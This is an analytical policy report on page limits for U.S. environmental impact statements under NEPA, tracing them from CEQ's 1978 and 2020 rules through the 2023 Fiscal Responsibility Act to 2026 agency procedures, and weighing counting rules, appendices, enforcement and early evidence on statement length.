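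As under the Interior order, an agency could decide without a signature that its proposal was unusual and go from 150 pages to 300. Going above 300 required a signature, but the signer worked for the agency, which might lose in court if the statement left something out. The signer therefore had the same reason as the statement's writers to accept a long one. Interior's assistant secretaries had that reason too, but their department's leaders were pressing them for shorter reviews. The Smokey Wire's *Let's Discuss* (2020), a post on a forest policy site, predicted that agencies would ignore the limits or make many exceptions.

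There was little chance to test the prediction. The rule covered reviews that began after 14 September 2020, and Interior estimated that the average statement took about four and a half years. A typical statement begun just after that date would therefore have appeared in early 2025, after Congress had replaced the limit. The Biden administration restored three parts of the 1978 regulations in April 2022 but left the 2020 page limit in place.

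### How the limit became law

The binding limit came out of a dispute over the federal debt ceiling. Garret Graves, a Republican congressman from Louisiana, had introduced the BUILDER Act, which would have written much of the 2020 regulation into NEPA, including the page limits. House Republicans put it into an energy bill that the House passed in March 2023, and then into a bill that offered to raise the debt ceiling in return for spending cuts and other concessions. Graves became one of the party's negotiators with the White House.

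The United States was then within weeks of being unable to pay all its bills. The negotiators reached a deal at the end of May, and President Biden signed the Fiscal Responsibility Act on 3 June 2023. Its NEPA section, which kept the title "Builder Act", provides that an impact statement "shall not exceed" 150 pages, or 300 for a proposal of "extraordinary complexity", not counting citations and appendices. An environmental assessment may not exceed 75 pages.

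Congress adopted its page limits without long study of its own. It took numbers that CEQ had chosen in 1978, by way of the 2020 regulation, and passed them as a small part of an urgent bargain about something else. The negotiators also dropped the BUILDER Act's restrictions on lawsuits, so agencies received a stricter limit and no protection from the suits that had given them a reason to write more. *Seven County* provided some of that protection two years later, but Congress could not have counted on it.

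The statute does not let a senior official approve a longer document, so an agency that wants 301 pages has no one to ask for permission. But Congress attached no penalty to the limit. It allowed a project's sponsor to go to court over a missed deadline and gave nobody a similar right over the page limit. In terms of the earlier calculation, the official who adds a doubtful section now breaks the law, but it is not clear that she faces any consequence. She might still comply because government lawyers dislike signing documents that violate a statute, or because her superiors insist.

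### What remained after CEQ withdrew its regulations

CEQ revised its regulations to match the statute in May 2024, and less than a year later it abolished them. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Carter's 1977 order and told CEQ to propose rescinding its NEPA regulations. CEQ concluded that without Carter's order it might have no power to bind other agencies, because NEPA itself gives it only an advisory role.

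This doubt dates back to at least January 1979, when *New Rules for the NEPA Process* reported that some observers questioned whether any of the laws CEQ had cited allowed it to impose uniform procedures on other agencies. The article found CEQ's answer at least partly convincing. The regulations survived for 46 years despite the doubt, but in 2025 CEQ accepted the doubters' argument.

The removal took effect that April. The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,000 submissions on it, about 90,000 of them form letters, and made no changes in response.

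The page limits survived the removal of CEQ's regulations because Congress had put them in the statute. The 1978 and 2020 versions no longer have legal force. An agency may explain in its own procedures how it will apply the statutory limit, but it cannot give itself permission to exceed 300 pages. The removal also eliminated CEQ's definition of a page, which makes it harder to determine whether a document meets the limit.

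A page limit lasted only as long as the authority behind it. One secretary could cancel Interior's order, and one president could undermine CEQ's regulations with a signature, but repealing the statute would take another act of Congress. However, nobody can adjust a statutory limit quickly if the numbers turn out to be wrong.

### Flexibility or a credible constraint

The best argument for a recommended limit is that proposals vary enormously. CEQ rejected uniform time limits in 1978 because the same law covered a pipeline across Alaska and a modest federal building in a historic district. It still gave both projects the same page limits, but added the word "normally" to allow for their differences. An author who knows the project can usually judge better than a regulator how many pages it needs, and a limit that forces the author to omit a serious risk is worse than one the author exceeds.

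The argument for a recommended limit assumes that authors use their freedom to serve readers. But agency officials were also protecting themselves against lawsuits, and the 1978 wording let them weigh their own legal safety against the time of people outside the agency. Unsurprisingly, many chose legal safety. A recommended limit may work well for authors who already want to be brief and need only a shared target, but the EIS record gives little reason to expect it to restrain anyone else.

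A binding limit helps the manager of an impact statement resist demands for more pages. If a lawyer wants another twenty on a remote effect, or a contractor has already written them, the manager can reply that the law doesn't allow it. She could not say that under the 1978 regulation, which let her exceed the limit. The statute may also help in court, since a judge can hardly expect exhaustive detail in a document that Congress has capped at 150 pages. But Congress did not tell judges to accept less analysis, and an agency can still lose for leaving out something important.

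A binding limit causes problems mostly in hard cases. A statement on a routine road-widening might fit into 150 pages with no loss, but one on a proposal that raises new kinds of harm, or affects several regions in different ways, might not fit into 300, and the law makes no exception for it. Authors will probably keep the extra material and move it into an appendix. That may be sensible if the appendix holds supporting data and the main text holds the reasoning, but it may also hide the difficult part of the analysis.

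Requiring an official's approval for exceptions is an attractive compromise because it allows them but makes someone answer for them. If the agency publishes the approvals, outsiders can also see how often it makes exceptions and why. The best evidence that this method can change what authors write comes from Interior, and it consists largely of the department's own unexplained averages. The choice of official matters at least as much as the requirement. An assistant secretary who had been told to cut reviews gave bureaus a reason to stay under the limit, but an official who shares the authors' fear of omissions will probably sign whatever they bring.

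## Deciding what counts toward the limit

Authors can meet a firm page limit by writing less, but also by shrinking the type, turning an argument into a table or moving a chapter to an appendix. Whoever drafts the limit therefore has to define length as carefully as they choose the number. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (Public Law 118-5) excludes "any citations or appendices" from its limits. But it does not define a page or the "extraordinary complexity" that raises the limit to 300 pages, and it does not specify who decides whether an action qualifies.

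### Printed pages or words

A printed page is a poor unit because authors control how much fits on it. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Definitions* (2020) therefore defined a page as 500 words, excluding maps, diagrams, graphs, tables and "other means of graphically displaying quantitative or geospatial information". This made the limits 75,000 words for an ordinary statement and 150,000 for a complex one. At 250 words a minute, a rough figure for adult reading speed, the county planner would need about five hours to read the prose of an ordinary statement and ten for a complex one.

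Federal appeals courts use a similar method. According to U.S. Courts' summary of the rules, a petition for permission to appeal may be up to 5,200 words if written on a computer, or 20 pages if handwritten or typewritten. Software counts words instantly, so a word limit avoids disputes about margins.

When the Council on Environmental Quality rewrote its regulations in 2024 to match the statute, it kept its definition of a page as 500 words and added citations to the material that doesn't count toward the limit, as it explained in *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*. The definition was removed a year later with the rest of the regulations, and each agency now chooses its own unit.

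The wording that the Council on Environmental Quality now suggests in its *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* returns to the physical page, specifying letter-size paper, one-inch margins, single spacing and 12-point type. A full page in that format holds roughly 500 words or a little more, so for plain text a physical page and a 500-word page are nearly the same length. But the template allows footnotes in 10-point type, which takes up less height and width, so a page of it holds about 44% more words. That gives an author who is short of room a reason to argue in the footnotes.

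The two units differ most in how they treat pictures. Under the template, a page with a map or graph on it counts toward the limit, and a fold-out map counts as one page. Forest Policy Pub's *Dan Farber Weighs in on NEPA Permitting Reform* reproduces criticism of the 2023 law by Farber, a law professor at Berkeley. He asked who still used page limits instead of word counts, and warned that a page limit could discourage the maps and graphics that make a statement understandable to the public. CEQ's 500-word page, which was then in force, avoided that problem, but the template has brought it back. The Hickory Creek experiment showed how much pictures can help readers, but agencies will be tempted to leave them out if each page of pictures means one less page of argument.

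Leaving graphics out of the count has a weakness too, because a table can hold prose. A table comparing five alternatives might contain several hundred words of argument per page. CEQ seems to have meant to exempt tables of numbers, but its definition could also be read to cover tables full of sentences. A rule could close this gap by counting the words in tables and exempting only images and figures.

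NASA's current rule, *Page limits* (14 CFR 1216.503, issued in July 2026), tries both to exclude graphics and to count them. Paragraph (a) excludes maps, diagrams, graphs and tables from the 150 pages, along with citations and appendices. Paragraph (d), which NASA took from CEQ's template, counts pages containing those graphics. In the template, that sentence ends there and a new one covers oversized items. The published NASA version runs the two sentences together, so a reader could conclude that graphics count only when they are larger than a letter-size page. This may be just a typing error. It may never matter at NASA, which writes few statements (CEQ found two for 2013 to 2018, averaging 256 pages), but an agency with longer statements could gain or lose dozens of pages depending on how the rule is read.

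### Which parts of the document count

Until 2023 the limit covered only the core chapters, including in the 2020 version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Page limits*. The summary, table of contents, list of preparers and index did not count toward it.

Congress instead limited "an environmental impact statement" and excluded only citations and appendices. On a literal reading, the summary and all other supporting pages now count, which would make the law stricter than any earlier version. CEQ's template and NASA's rule are less strict because they limit the "text" of an ordinary statement, but neither defines "text."

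The literal reading also gives agencies a reason to move public comments and replies to an appendix. Under the 1978 regulation, comments and replies did not count toward the limit, wherever an agency printed them. Under the statute, replies appear to count in the main volume but not in an appendix.

An agency can also shorten a final statement without moving or cutting anything. When comments call only for minor corrections, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) let the agency attach a list of changes to the draft instead of rewriting it. CEQ found 20 such final statements between 2010 and 2017. It counted an average of 152 pages for these statements, excluding the drafts. Readers also need the draft to understand such a statement, and it may be several hundred pages longer. A limit should therefore specify whether it applies to the document an agency issues or to everything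 a reader needs to follow it.

Some federal rules count almost everything toward the limit. When the Federal Communications Commission decides how much profit a regulated telephone company may earn, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Page limitations for rate of return submissions* gives each participant 70 double-spaced pages for its main case. That total includes attachments, appendices, testimony and data, and excludes only tables of contents and summaries of argument. Participants therefore gain nothing by moving text to an appendix, but the more evidence they supply, the less room they have for argument. This suits a contest in which each side has 70 pages and can supply what the other left out. Opponents of a dam or a pipeline have no equivalent document, and depend on the agency's environmental impact statement for most of their facts.

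### One statement under five counting rules

CEQ's averages for final statements illustrate how much these choices matter. Core text averaged 489 pages and supporting material 178 pages in 2018, and appendices averaged 1,042 pages from 2013 to 2018. CEQ did not report how many of the core pages were graphics or how many words were on the rest. Suppose that 89 of the core pages are maps, graphs and numerical tables, and that the other 400 have 400 words each, or 160,000 words in all. Suppose also that a page in the template's format has 500 words, and that "text" in the template means the core chapters.

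| Counting rule | What it counts | Length in pages |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | Everything the agency published | 1,709 |
| 2023 statute, read literally | The main document, without citations | A little under 667 |
| 1978 regulation | Core chapters as printed | 489 |
| CEQ's 2025 template | Core chapters in the standard format, with graphics | 409 |
| 2020 regulation | Core chapters in 500-word pages, without graphics | 320 |

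NASA's rule would give either 320 or 409 pages, depending on which paragraph applied.

The statement is over 300 pages under every counting rule. Measured by its 160,000 words, it is 20 pages over, and an editor could cut that much without losing anything important. If all 667 pages count, more than 360 would have to go, which is over half the document, and the agency would probably move most of them to an appendix. The choice of rule changes the measured length by a factor of two, as large as the gap between the ordinary limit and the limit for complex projects, but the agency publishes 1,709 pages in every case.

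### Extraordinary complexity

The 1978 and 2020 regulations allowed 300 pages for a proposal of "unusual scope or complexity". Congress dropped "scope" and changed "unusual" to "extraordinary". A grazing plan for ten million acres might have qualified under the older wording because of its size alone, but it might not qualify under the statute if the questions it raises are familiar.

It is also unclear whether "extraordinary" means extraordinary among projects that need an impact statement or among federal actions generally. The exception should be rare if agencies compare a project only with others that need a statement. But agencies write impact statements for 1% or less of their actions, so nearly every project that needs one is complex compared with ordinary federal business, and almost any statement could have 300 pages under the broader comparison.

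In its template, CEQ lets the agency writing the statement decide whether its project is extraordinarily complex, and so gets 300 pages instead of 150. It also invites each agency to list typical complex actions or the factors it will consider. NASA's rule gives NASA the same decision without listing either. Of the 2018 statements, 49% had a core text of more than 300 printed pages, so many agencies will want the higher limit. A court that follows *Seven County* would probably defer to an agency's view that its own project was extraordinarily complex. In that case, any agency that wanted the 300-page limit could use it.

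Federal highway and transit regulations (23 CFR 771.138) limit the statement to 200 pages "to the maximum extent practicable" for projects that follow a special review procedure in highway law, though the agency may set a new limit. Other highway and transit projects have the ordinary limits of 150 and 300 pages.

The template and NASA's rule both require an agency to decide whether a project is complex "at the earliest possible stage" of preparing the statement. This stops authors from calling a project complex only after they have written 280 pages. However, an agency knows least about a project at the beginning. A field survey in the second summer may find a rare species or an old chemical dump, and it is unclear from either text whether the agency may then change its decision. A drafter could require the agency to decide at the end of scoping, when it has heard from opponents and experts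 but has not begun to write, and to publish its reasons.

### Displacement into appendices

Displacement means moving material from a part of a document that has a limit to a part that doesn't. Several people expected it as soon as Congress acted in 2023. Farber called the page limit "meaningless" because the extra material would go into the appendices. John Hansel is a consultant at ICF, a firm that helps agencies and companies prepare environmental reviews. In *New amendments to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023*, Hansel (2023) also predicted that lengthy technical analyses would move to appendices and that the main document would become an extended executive summary.

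They disagreed about whether this was bad. Hansel thought that decision-makers and the public were unlikely to read a long document anyway, and that a good, concise main document could serve most of them "just fine". His argument has some force, but it depends on the main document being a fair summary. The author chooses what to put in it, and a reader who stops there cannot tell what the author left out.

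These were predictions that nobody could have tested by then. Agencies rarely have a reason to write in an impact statement that they moved a chapter to an appendix to get under the limit, so direct admissions are probably scarce. The appendices that CEQ counted for 2013 to 2018 were already very long, although most agencies then faced no consequence for a long main text. Long appendices alone therefore don't prove that agencies moved material to meet a limit, and a test would have to compare similar projects before and after a limit took hold.

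The Interior Department's *Sample Page Budget for Initial Planning*, written for its staff, is the best evidence that agencies plan for the page limit. It divided the 150 or 300 pages among the parts of a statement and listed what to keep, what to delete, and what to move to an appendix or a separate reference document.

| Part of the statement | Simple project | Complex project | Material to move out |
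|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 7 pages | 12 pages | Scoping information |
| Purpose and need | 2 | 4 | Background |
| Alternatives | 15 | 30 | Options and issues not analysed |
| Existing environment | 38 | 80 | Highly detailed description |
| Consequences | 88 | 174 | Detailed scenario and methodology |
| Appendices | 150 | 300 | Detail available elsewhere |

The first five rows add up to the limit. The table of contents, consultation record, list of preparers and index did not count toward it, and the budget allowed 12 pages for them in a simple project and 25 in a complex one. In total, Interior planned for a "150-page" statement to run to 312 pages and a "300-page" statement to run to 625.

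The budget set a separate length for the appendices and called for deleting some material, such as accounts of the regulatory framework and copies of consultation letters, instead of moving it. Congress did not copy either of these good features. An agency that kept to the budget would have published far fewer pages than the 2013 to 2018 average, even counting the appendices. But it was only a planning aid that bureaus did not have to follow.

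The Interior Department also warned its staff against simply moving material into appendices. Its *Document the Details Elsewhere* advised them to reduce the number and size of long appendices, including replies to comments. It suggested searchable technical reports and web pages that several reviews could share, with a brief summary in the main text. It told staff to keep data sets and detailed analyses in the decision file, the agency's record of how it reached the decision.

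Fifteen forest-thinning projects in one district can save work by citing one shared technical report on soils instead of describing the same soils fifteen times. One commenter on Forest Policy Pub, who reviews regulatory documents for a living, called Forest Service statements a "cut and paste dump" from earlier ones. That is one person's impression, but text pasted this way belongs in a single document that later statements can cite. Advice to shrink the appendices can also make a statement harder to check if it leaves analysis only in the decision file, where outsiders have more trouble finding it.

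### What belongs in an appendix

The 1978 regulations defined appendices broadly. An appendix consisted of material that the agency prepared in connection with the statement. It normally substantiated an analysis fundamental to the statement and was "analytic and relevant to the decision". The agency could circulate it with the statement or supply it on request.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), guidance that CEQ has since withdrawn, explained what belonged in the body of a statement and what belonged in the appendix. The body had to give officials and the public all the information they needed to make the decision and to see that the agency had examined every significant factor. Long technical discussions of models or baseline studies belonged in the appendix. If only people with technical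 training were likely to understand a passage, the agency was to move it to the appendix and summarize the analysis and its conclusions in plain language in the body.

This test is easy to apply because it sorts material by difficulty, but it can go wrong when the difficult part is also the decisive one. The required plain summary was meant to prevent that, but it works only if it includes the assumptions the result depends on.

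Incorporation by reference goes a step further, because the agency cites an existing document as part of its analysis instead of printing the material. The 1981 guidance suggested this for other impact statements, published research and technical background papers. The regulations required it wherever it would cut bulk without impeding review, and attached conditions. The 2020 version, in the Federal Register's *Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2020), required the agency to cite the material, briefly describe it, and make it reasonably available for inspection within the time allowed for comment. The agency could not incorporate anything that relied on proprietary data unavailable for review.

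CEQ's template keeps the requirements to cite and describe incorporated material, and adds that an agency will not use incorporation "as a means to evade the statutory page limits". But it no longer ties the material's availability to the comment period, which many agencies no longer have to hold on a draft, and it drops the ban on incorporating unavailable proprietary data. An agency that adopts the template as written could rest a conclusion on a company's confidential study, provided that it made the study "reasonably available", a phrase the template does not define.

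### What the courts have required

An appendix is part of the impact statement, so a judge can normally consider the analysis in it. Judges have been less willing to accept analysis that appears nowhere in the statement. In *Grazing Fields Farm v. Goldschmidt* (1980), a Massachusetts highway case, a federal appeals court held that studies in the agency's files could not make up for an inadequate statement. The court wanted the public and other agencies to be able to see the analysis.

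In *Kern v. Bureau of Land Management* (2002), another appeals court applied similar reasoning when the Bureau relied on a citation to its own guidelines for controlling a root disease that kills Port Orford cedar trees. The court held that the guidelines could not stand in for analysis in the statement because they had never gone through environmental review.

The two cases protect outsiders against analysis that they had no chance to see. They do not bar long appendices, and even an appendix that nobody could realistically read would pass that test. The 2004 ruling against documents "indecipherable to the public" is more relevant to unreadable appendices. An opponent could cite it against an agency that put a crucial analysis only in a technical appendix. But since *Seven County*, courts have to give agencies more latitude over how much detail a statement contains, and they may extend that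 latitude to where that detail appears.

### The 2025 restrictions

The agencies' new procedures deal with displacement more directly. *NEPA in Flux* (Lipinski, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) reports that several of them restrict what appendices may contain. In the template, an appendix may hold "voluminous materials", such as scientific tables, collections of data and statistical calculations, that support the analysis in the main text. It is "not to be used to provide additional substantive analysis", because that would circumvent the page limits that Congress set. NASA adopted the restriction word for word in 2026.

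The restriction on analysis in appendices reverses the 1978 position, under which an appendix was normally supposed to be analytic. It also goes beyond the statute, which excludes appendices from the page count without restricting what they contain. The restriction therefore has weaker legal authority than the page limit, and an agency can change it by revising its own procedures.

Supporting material will be hard to separate from substantive analysis. In an appendix on air pollution from a new mine, a table of predicted dust levels is data, while a discussion of whether those levels would harm people in the nearest town is analysis. But the appendix also has to explain why the modellers used wind records from an airport thirty miles away, and that explanation is both supporting material and analysis. Readers need it to check the model, but an agency that reads the restriction strictly would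 either leave it out or use limited main-text pages for it.

The restriction also varies across agencies. Beveridge & Diamond's *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025) lists the same basic page limits for Interior, Transportation, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Department of Energy. But the same limit can still produce different documents if agencies define a page, text or an appendix differently. Lipinski and colleagues warn that such differences will cause trouble for projects that need approval from several agencies, such as long power lines.

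### When moving detail helps the reader

The Alaska pipeline statements buried their crucial analysis under technical material, which shows why a total ban on moving material to appendices would be a mistake. If species lists, raw measurements and model equations go in an appendix, an official can find the comparison of routes and a specialist can still look up the details.

Moving material to an appendix causes problems when the main text no longer lets readers see why the conclusion might be wrong. Suppose the main text of an impact statement on a dam says the project would reduce a river's salmon by 5%, while an appendix explains that this figure assumes average rainfall and that the loss in a dry year would be 40%. A court would probably find that the agency had disclosed both figures, but a planner with time to read only the main text would think the risk to the salmon was small.

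Interior invited this kind of mistake by telling authors, in its page budget, to move the "detailed scenario and methodology" out of the chapter on consequences. In a statement on oil leasing, the scenario is the assumption about how many wells companies will drill. Readers need that number because most of the predicted harm depends on it, but they can do without the spreadsheet behind it.

A drafter can allow for this by requiring the main text to contain every conclusion, the assumptions that would change it if they were wrong, and any result in the appendix that counts against it, with a page reference for each. In the salmon example, that would add one sentence. A restriction like the one in the 2025 template might keep the dry-year analysis out of the appendix, but it does not require the agency to put the analysis in the main text, and an agency already at 300 pages might drop it altogether.

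## Enforcing the limit and checking whether it worked

Rules about footnotes, graphics and appendices matter only if someone checks the statement against the limit and can act if it is too long. In 2023, Congress didn't give anyone that job. The agency that writes the statement also counts the pages, decides whether the project is complex enough to allow 300, and publishes the statement.

### Who can act when a statement is too long

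A project's sponsor has the clearest right to go to court, but only over missed deadlines. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, as amended in 2023, an agency must finish an impact statement within two years and an environmental assessment within one. The clock starts at the earliest of three events: the agency decides that the project needs the document, tells the applicant that its application for a right-of-way is complete, or gives notice that it intends to prepare the document. If the agency is late, the sponsor can petition a court, which must set a new deadline, normally no more than 90 days away. The petition must concern "an applicable deadline", and there is no equivalent for page limits.

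Even the deadline is fairly flexible. An agency that expects to miss it may set a new one after consulting the applicant, provided it adds only as much time as it needs. A sponsor could dispute how much time the agency needed, but has less to petition about once the date has been moved.

The head of each lead agency must also report every year to two congressional committees on the reviews that missed their deadlines, naming the office responsible and explaining the delay. No one has to report statements that exceed the page limit, so a committee would have to ask about them or count the pages itself.

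This difference matters near the end of a review. Suppose a manager has a 380-page draft and one month left, and cutting 80 pages would take two months because her specialists have to agree on what goes. If she publishes on time, the sponsor has no grounds for a petition and the agency has nothing to explain to Congress, whereas cutting first would make her miss the deadline. Over a whole review, the deadline may instead lead to a shorter document, since authors have less time to write in two years than in four.

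Opponents of a project could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an action that is "not in accordance with law". That seems to cover a 400-page statement. But they would have to show that the extra pages caused harm, and judges disregard errors that made no difference to the outcome. Someone like the county planner, who had too little time to read the document, might have the best case. No court appears to have rejected an impact statement for exceeding the page limit.

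A judge who agreed with the planner would also struggle to find a useful remedy, because ordering the agency to cut the statement would delay the project only to remove information. The remedy is now even weaker. President Trump has signed the permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026) explains that under the Senate's text, a court that finds a NEPA violation can only return the approval to the agency for correction within 180 days, and the project can go ahead in the meantime. The planner would therefore get, at best, a shorter statement about a project already under construction.

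The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is well placed to notice long statements because it keeps a government-wide database of them and comments on those other agencies write. But ArentFox Schiff's *What You Should Know About EPA's Recent Actions to Narrow Scope* reports that in June 2026 EPA's deputy administrator told reviewers to concentrate on the agency's own statutory responsibilities. Reviewers with those instructions are unlikely to start objecting to page counts, and the 2023 law gives them no power to send a statement back.

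### Certification

In 2025 the Interior Department and several other agencies adopted the nearest thing to an enforcement mechanism, a certificate that the responsible official signs and includes in the statement. The official certifies that the agency considered the factors NEPA requires and made a good-faith effort to document the most important ones within the page limit. The certificate also states that the agency used its expert judgement to set these priorities, and that anything the statement covers briefly or leaves out would not have meaningfully informed the decision.

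The certificate covers effort and priorities rather than a number. An official who tried hard to reach 300 pages could arguably sign one honestly for a statement of 340. Lawyers who file briefs in federal appeals courts must also certify the length of their briefs, but their certificate gives the word count, so a clerk can check it in seconds and the court can refuse a brief that is too long.

Under the 2020 regulation, a senior official had to sign only when a statement exceeded the page limit. Certification now requires an official to sign for every statement, so a signature is routine and no longer marks an exception. In both cases the signer works for the agency.

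The certificate may be more useful to the agency's lawyers than to readers. In 1978 CEQ had to trust judges to accept short statements. A certificate puts the agency's reason for leaving things out on the record, where a judge can defer to it. But one paragraph covers every omission without naming any, so a judge can't tell whether the agency considered a topic and dropped it or never thought of it. A careful judge may want more before deferring.

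Outsiders will also find the certificate hard to enforce. The Interior Department (2026) now keeps most of its NEPA procedures in a handbook outside the Code of Federal Regulations, under a final rule that took effect on 24 February 2026. It describes the procedures as applying only to its internal processes. Interior can presumably rewrite a handbook more easily than a regulation, and anyone suing over a missing or careless certificate would first have to persuade the court that the handbook binds the department.

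### EPA's 2026 proposal

EPA was late in revising its own procedures. On 24 June 2026 it proposed to write the statutory page limits into its rules, to finish its impact statements within two years, and to certify that it had met its statutory deadlines (EPA 2026). The 2023 statute already bound EPA, like other agencies, to what ArentFox Schiff calls "hard page limits", and EPA's announcement mentions no penalty for exceeding them.

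The proposal would make larger changes to publication and scope. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, it would make publishing draft statements optional and restrict reviews to the foreseeable direct effects of EPA's actions. Its practical reach would be small, though, because EPA takes few actions that trigger a NEPA review (Bracewell, 2026).

According to Goldberg Segalla (2026), supporters argued that the change would shorten reviews and bring EPA into line with other agencies, while critics said it put speed ahead of the quality of information. The California Attorney General's Office and other states filed joint comments stressing Congress's wish for "thorough and careful review". The comment period closed on 27 July. As of 26 November, Johansson (2026), in *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses*, had found no confirmation that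 EPA had finalized the rule.

EPA's announcement justified the cap by citing an average final statement length of 661 pages. That figure is CEQ's average for whole main documents, but CEQ's template and NASA's rule apply the cap to the text alone, so the comparison exaggerates how far the average statement exceeds the cap.

### What the Clean Air Task Force measured

In September 2026 the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that works for a zero-emissions energy system, published the first substantial measurement of statements after the 2023 law. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) used NEPATEC 2.0, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's searchable dataset of more than 120,000 NEPA documents from 60,000 reviews. It analysed the roughly 32,000 reviews that involved energy, from solar farms to pipelines. Agencies had handled 91% of these with categorical exclusions, so the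 page limits were relevant to fewer than 3,000.

To measure length, the researchers divided the number of words in the body of each document by 500, the number of words in a page under CEQ's old definition. They left out appendices in the same file and pages with little text. They then sorted the documents by whether the agency made its decision before or after 3 June 2023, the day the law took effect.

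| Length of energy-related impact statements, in 500-word pages | Decided before the law | Decided after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 317 | 269 |
| Median | 260 | 212 |

The mean and median lengths both fell by 48 pages, or 15% and 18% respectively. At 250 words a minute, that would save the county planner a little over an hour and a half, but the average statement would still take her about nine hours to read. Environmental assessments hardly changed in length, probably because most were already under their 75-page limit.

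Of the impact statements decided after the law, 32% were 150 pages or shorter, 33% were between 151 and 300, and 35% were longer than 300. Among environmental assessments, 83% met the 75-page limit.

As with CEQ's 2018 figures, the compliance rate for impact statements can only be given as a range, here 32% to 65%, because it depends on how many statements between 150 and 300 pages qualified for the higher limit. Zapatka and Landau describe the majority as compliant, which assumes that all of these statements qualified. The median before the law was 260 pages, so more than half of the earlier statements were also within 300 pages.

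The 35% figure is more informative because those statements were longer than the law now allows for any project. No agency appears to have faced a penalty for their length.

### How far to trust the 48 pages

Zapatka and Landau acknowledge that the fall in length is only correlated with the law, and they had no comparable group of statements that the law did not cover. The average length of energy statements already varied considerably before Congress acted. The same law also set the two-year deadline, and in 2025 CEQ withdrew its regulations, agencies rewrote their procedures, and the Supreme Court decided *Seven County*. If simple projects also made up a larger share of the statements finished after 2023, the average would have fallen even if the law had not shortened any individual statement.

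Sorting by decision date also creates a problem. Impact statements for low-carbon energy projects in the dataset took a median of 33 months. A review of that length that began the day the law passed would have finished in March 2026, but the dataset ends in 2025. So most of the statements in the "after" column probably came from reviews already under way when the law passed, and the rest from unusually quick ones.

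These two groups bias the result in opposite directions. An agency with a half-written statement in June 2023 may have left it long, which would make the law look less effective than it is. The quick reviews were probably for simpler projects that needed fewer pages, which would make the law look more effective. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

Zapatka and Landau also did not count appendices, so their study gives little evidence on whether agencies moved text there, and they did not test whether the shorter statements were better or worse.

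The new average of 269 pages should be compared with Zapatka and Landau's own average of 317 before the law, not with CEQ's average of 661. CEQ counted the PDF pages of the entire main document for every kind of project, while Zapatka and Landau counted words in the body and looked only at energy projects. Comparing 269 with 661 would wrongly suggest that statements have shrunk by more than half, which could mislead readers more than any of the problems above.

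The law probably shortened energy statements somewhat, an effect Zapatka and Landau call likely but not definitive. The 15% fall is about what one might expect from a limit with no penalty, but it is small enough that the other changes could explain all of it.

A better check would sort reviews by the date they began, compare similar projects, and count the words in appendices as well as in the main text. It would also record which statements claimed extraordinary complexity. Counting is now easy, at least for impact statements, because the dataset covers them broadly from 2012 onwards. Its coverage of environmental assessments is substantially complete only for the Department of Energy and the Bureau of Land Management. The main obstacle is that some reviews that began in 2023 will not finish for years, and until they do, early results will lean towards fast, simple reviews.

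### Review times since 2023

Supporters of the 2023 law mostly promised speed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), which favours less regulation, complained that an impact statement took an average of 4.5 years and often ran to thousands of pages. It called the NEPA process a "major bottleneck" for infrastructure, including low-carbon energy. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *How Does the Fiscal Responsibility Act Reform Permitting and Environmental Review?* (2023) noted that several of the law's reforms matched what the Center's task force had recommended two years earlier.

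Nobody yet knows how much of any improvement is due to the page limits, because Congress imposed them on the same day as the deadlines and on the same documents. If reviews have become faster, the deadlines are the likelier cause, because a sponsor can go to court over a missed deadline. Zapatka and Landau left the effect of the deadlines to later work.

Their medians are 33 months for low-carbon energy projects generally and 21 months for solar projects. The gap between these and the 4.5-year average doesn't show that reviews have become faster, because the medians pool reviews from before and after the law. A few very slow reviews also raise an average much more than a median, and the 4.5-year figure covered other kinds of project as well. Many documents in the dataset lacked a start or end date. In June 2026, EPA was still citing an average of about four years.

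Length and delay may also be only loosely linked. A shorter document takes less time to write and check, but a field survey of nesting birds takes a season whether the agency describes it in two pages or twenty, and how long consultation with other agencies takes depends on their staff.

Tiered review was associated with a much larger time saving in the study. An agency first studies a whole programme, such as solar development across several states, and then relies on that analysis when it reviews a particular site. The median tiered impact statement took 593 days, against 1,087 for a standard one, but the samples were small and the figures leave out the time agencies spent on the first, broad study. Tiered environmental assessments took longer than standard ones, 734 days against 421, so a tiered assessment saves time when it replaces a full impact statement. Tiering might also shorten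 documents, though a reader who wanted the whole analysis would need both the broad study and the site review.

Agencies can also do more of the work before the clock starts, which shortens their recorded times without finishing projects any sooner. Johansson similarly points out that a deadline for the impact statement does not tell a sponsor when the approval will arrive. The new permitting law may close part of this gap. The National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026) reports that the version introduced in September 2026 gave an agency 60 days to decide whether an application was complete and another 60 to choose the level of review. Congress has again written detailed rules about time, but Holland & Knight's list of the late changes to the bill's NEPA provisions includes nothing about page limits.

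### Lawsuits

Another worry about binding limits is that agencies will lose more often in court, because a statement held to 150 pages will leave out something opponents can find. Zapatka and Landau still warn that agencies that cut back analysis and public input to save time risk more litigation later.

The evidence so far can't settle this. Until December 2026 challengers generally had six years to sue, so even a statement from 2024 might still be challenged. More importantly, less than two years after the limits became binding, *Seven County* made NEPA cases harder for challengers to win. That ruling will be the obvious explanation for any fall in the number of successful challenges, while a rise could be caused by the thinner procedures that agencies adopted in 2025.

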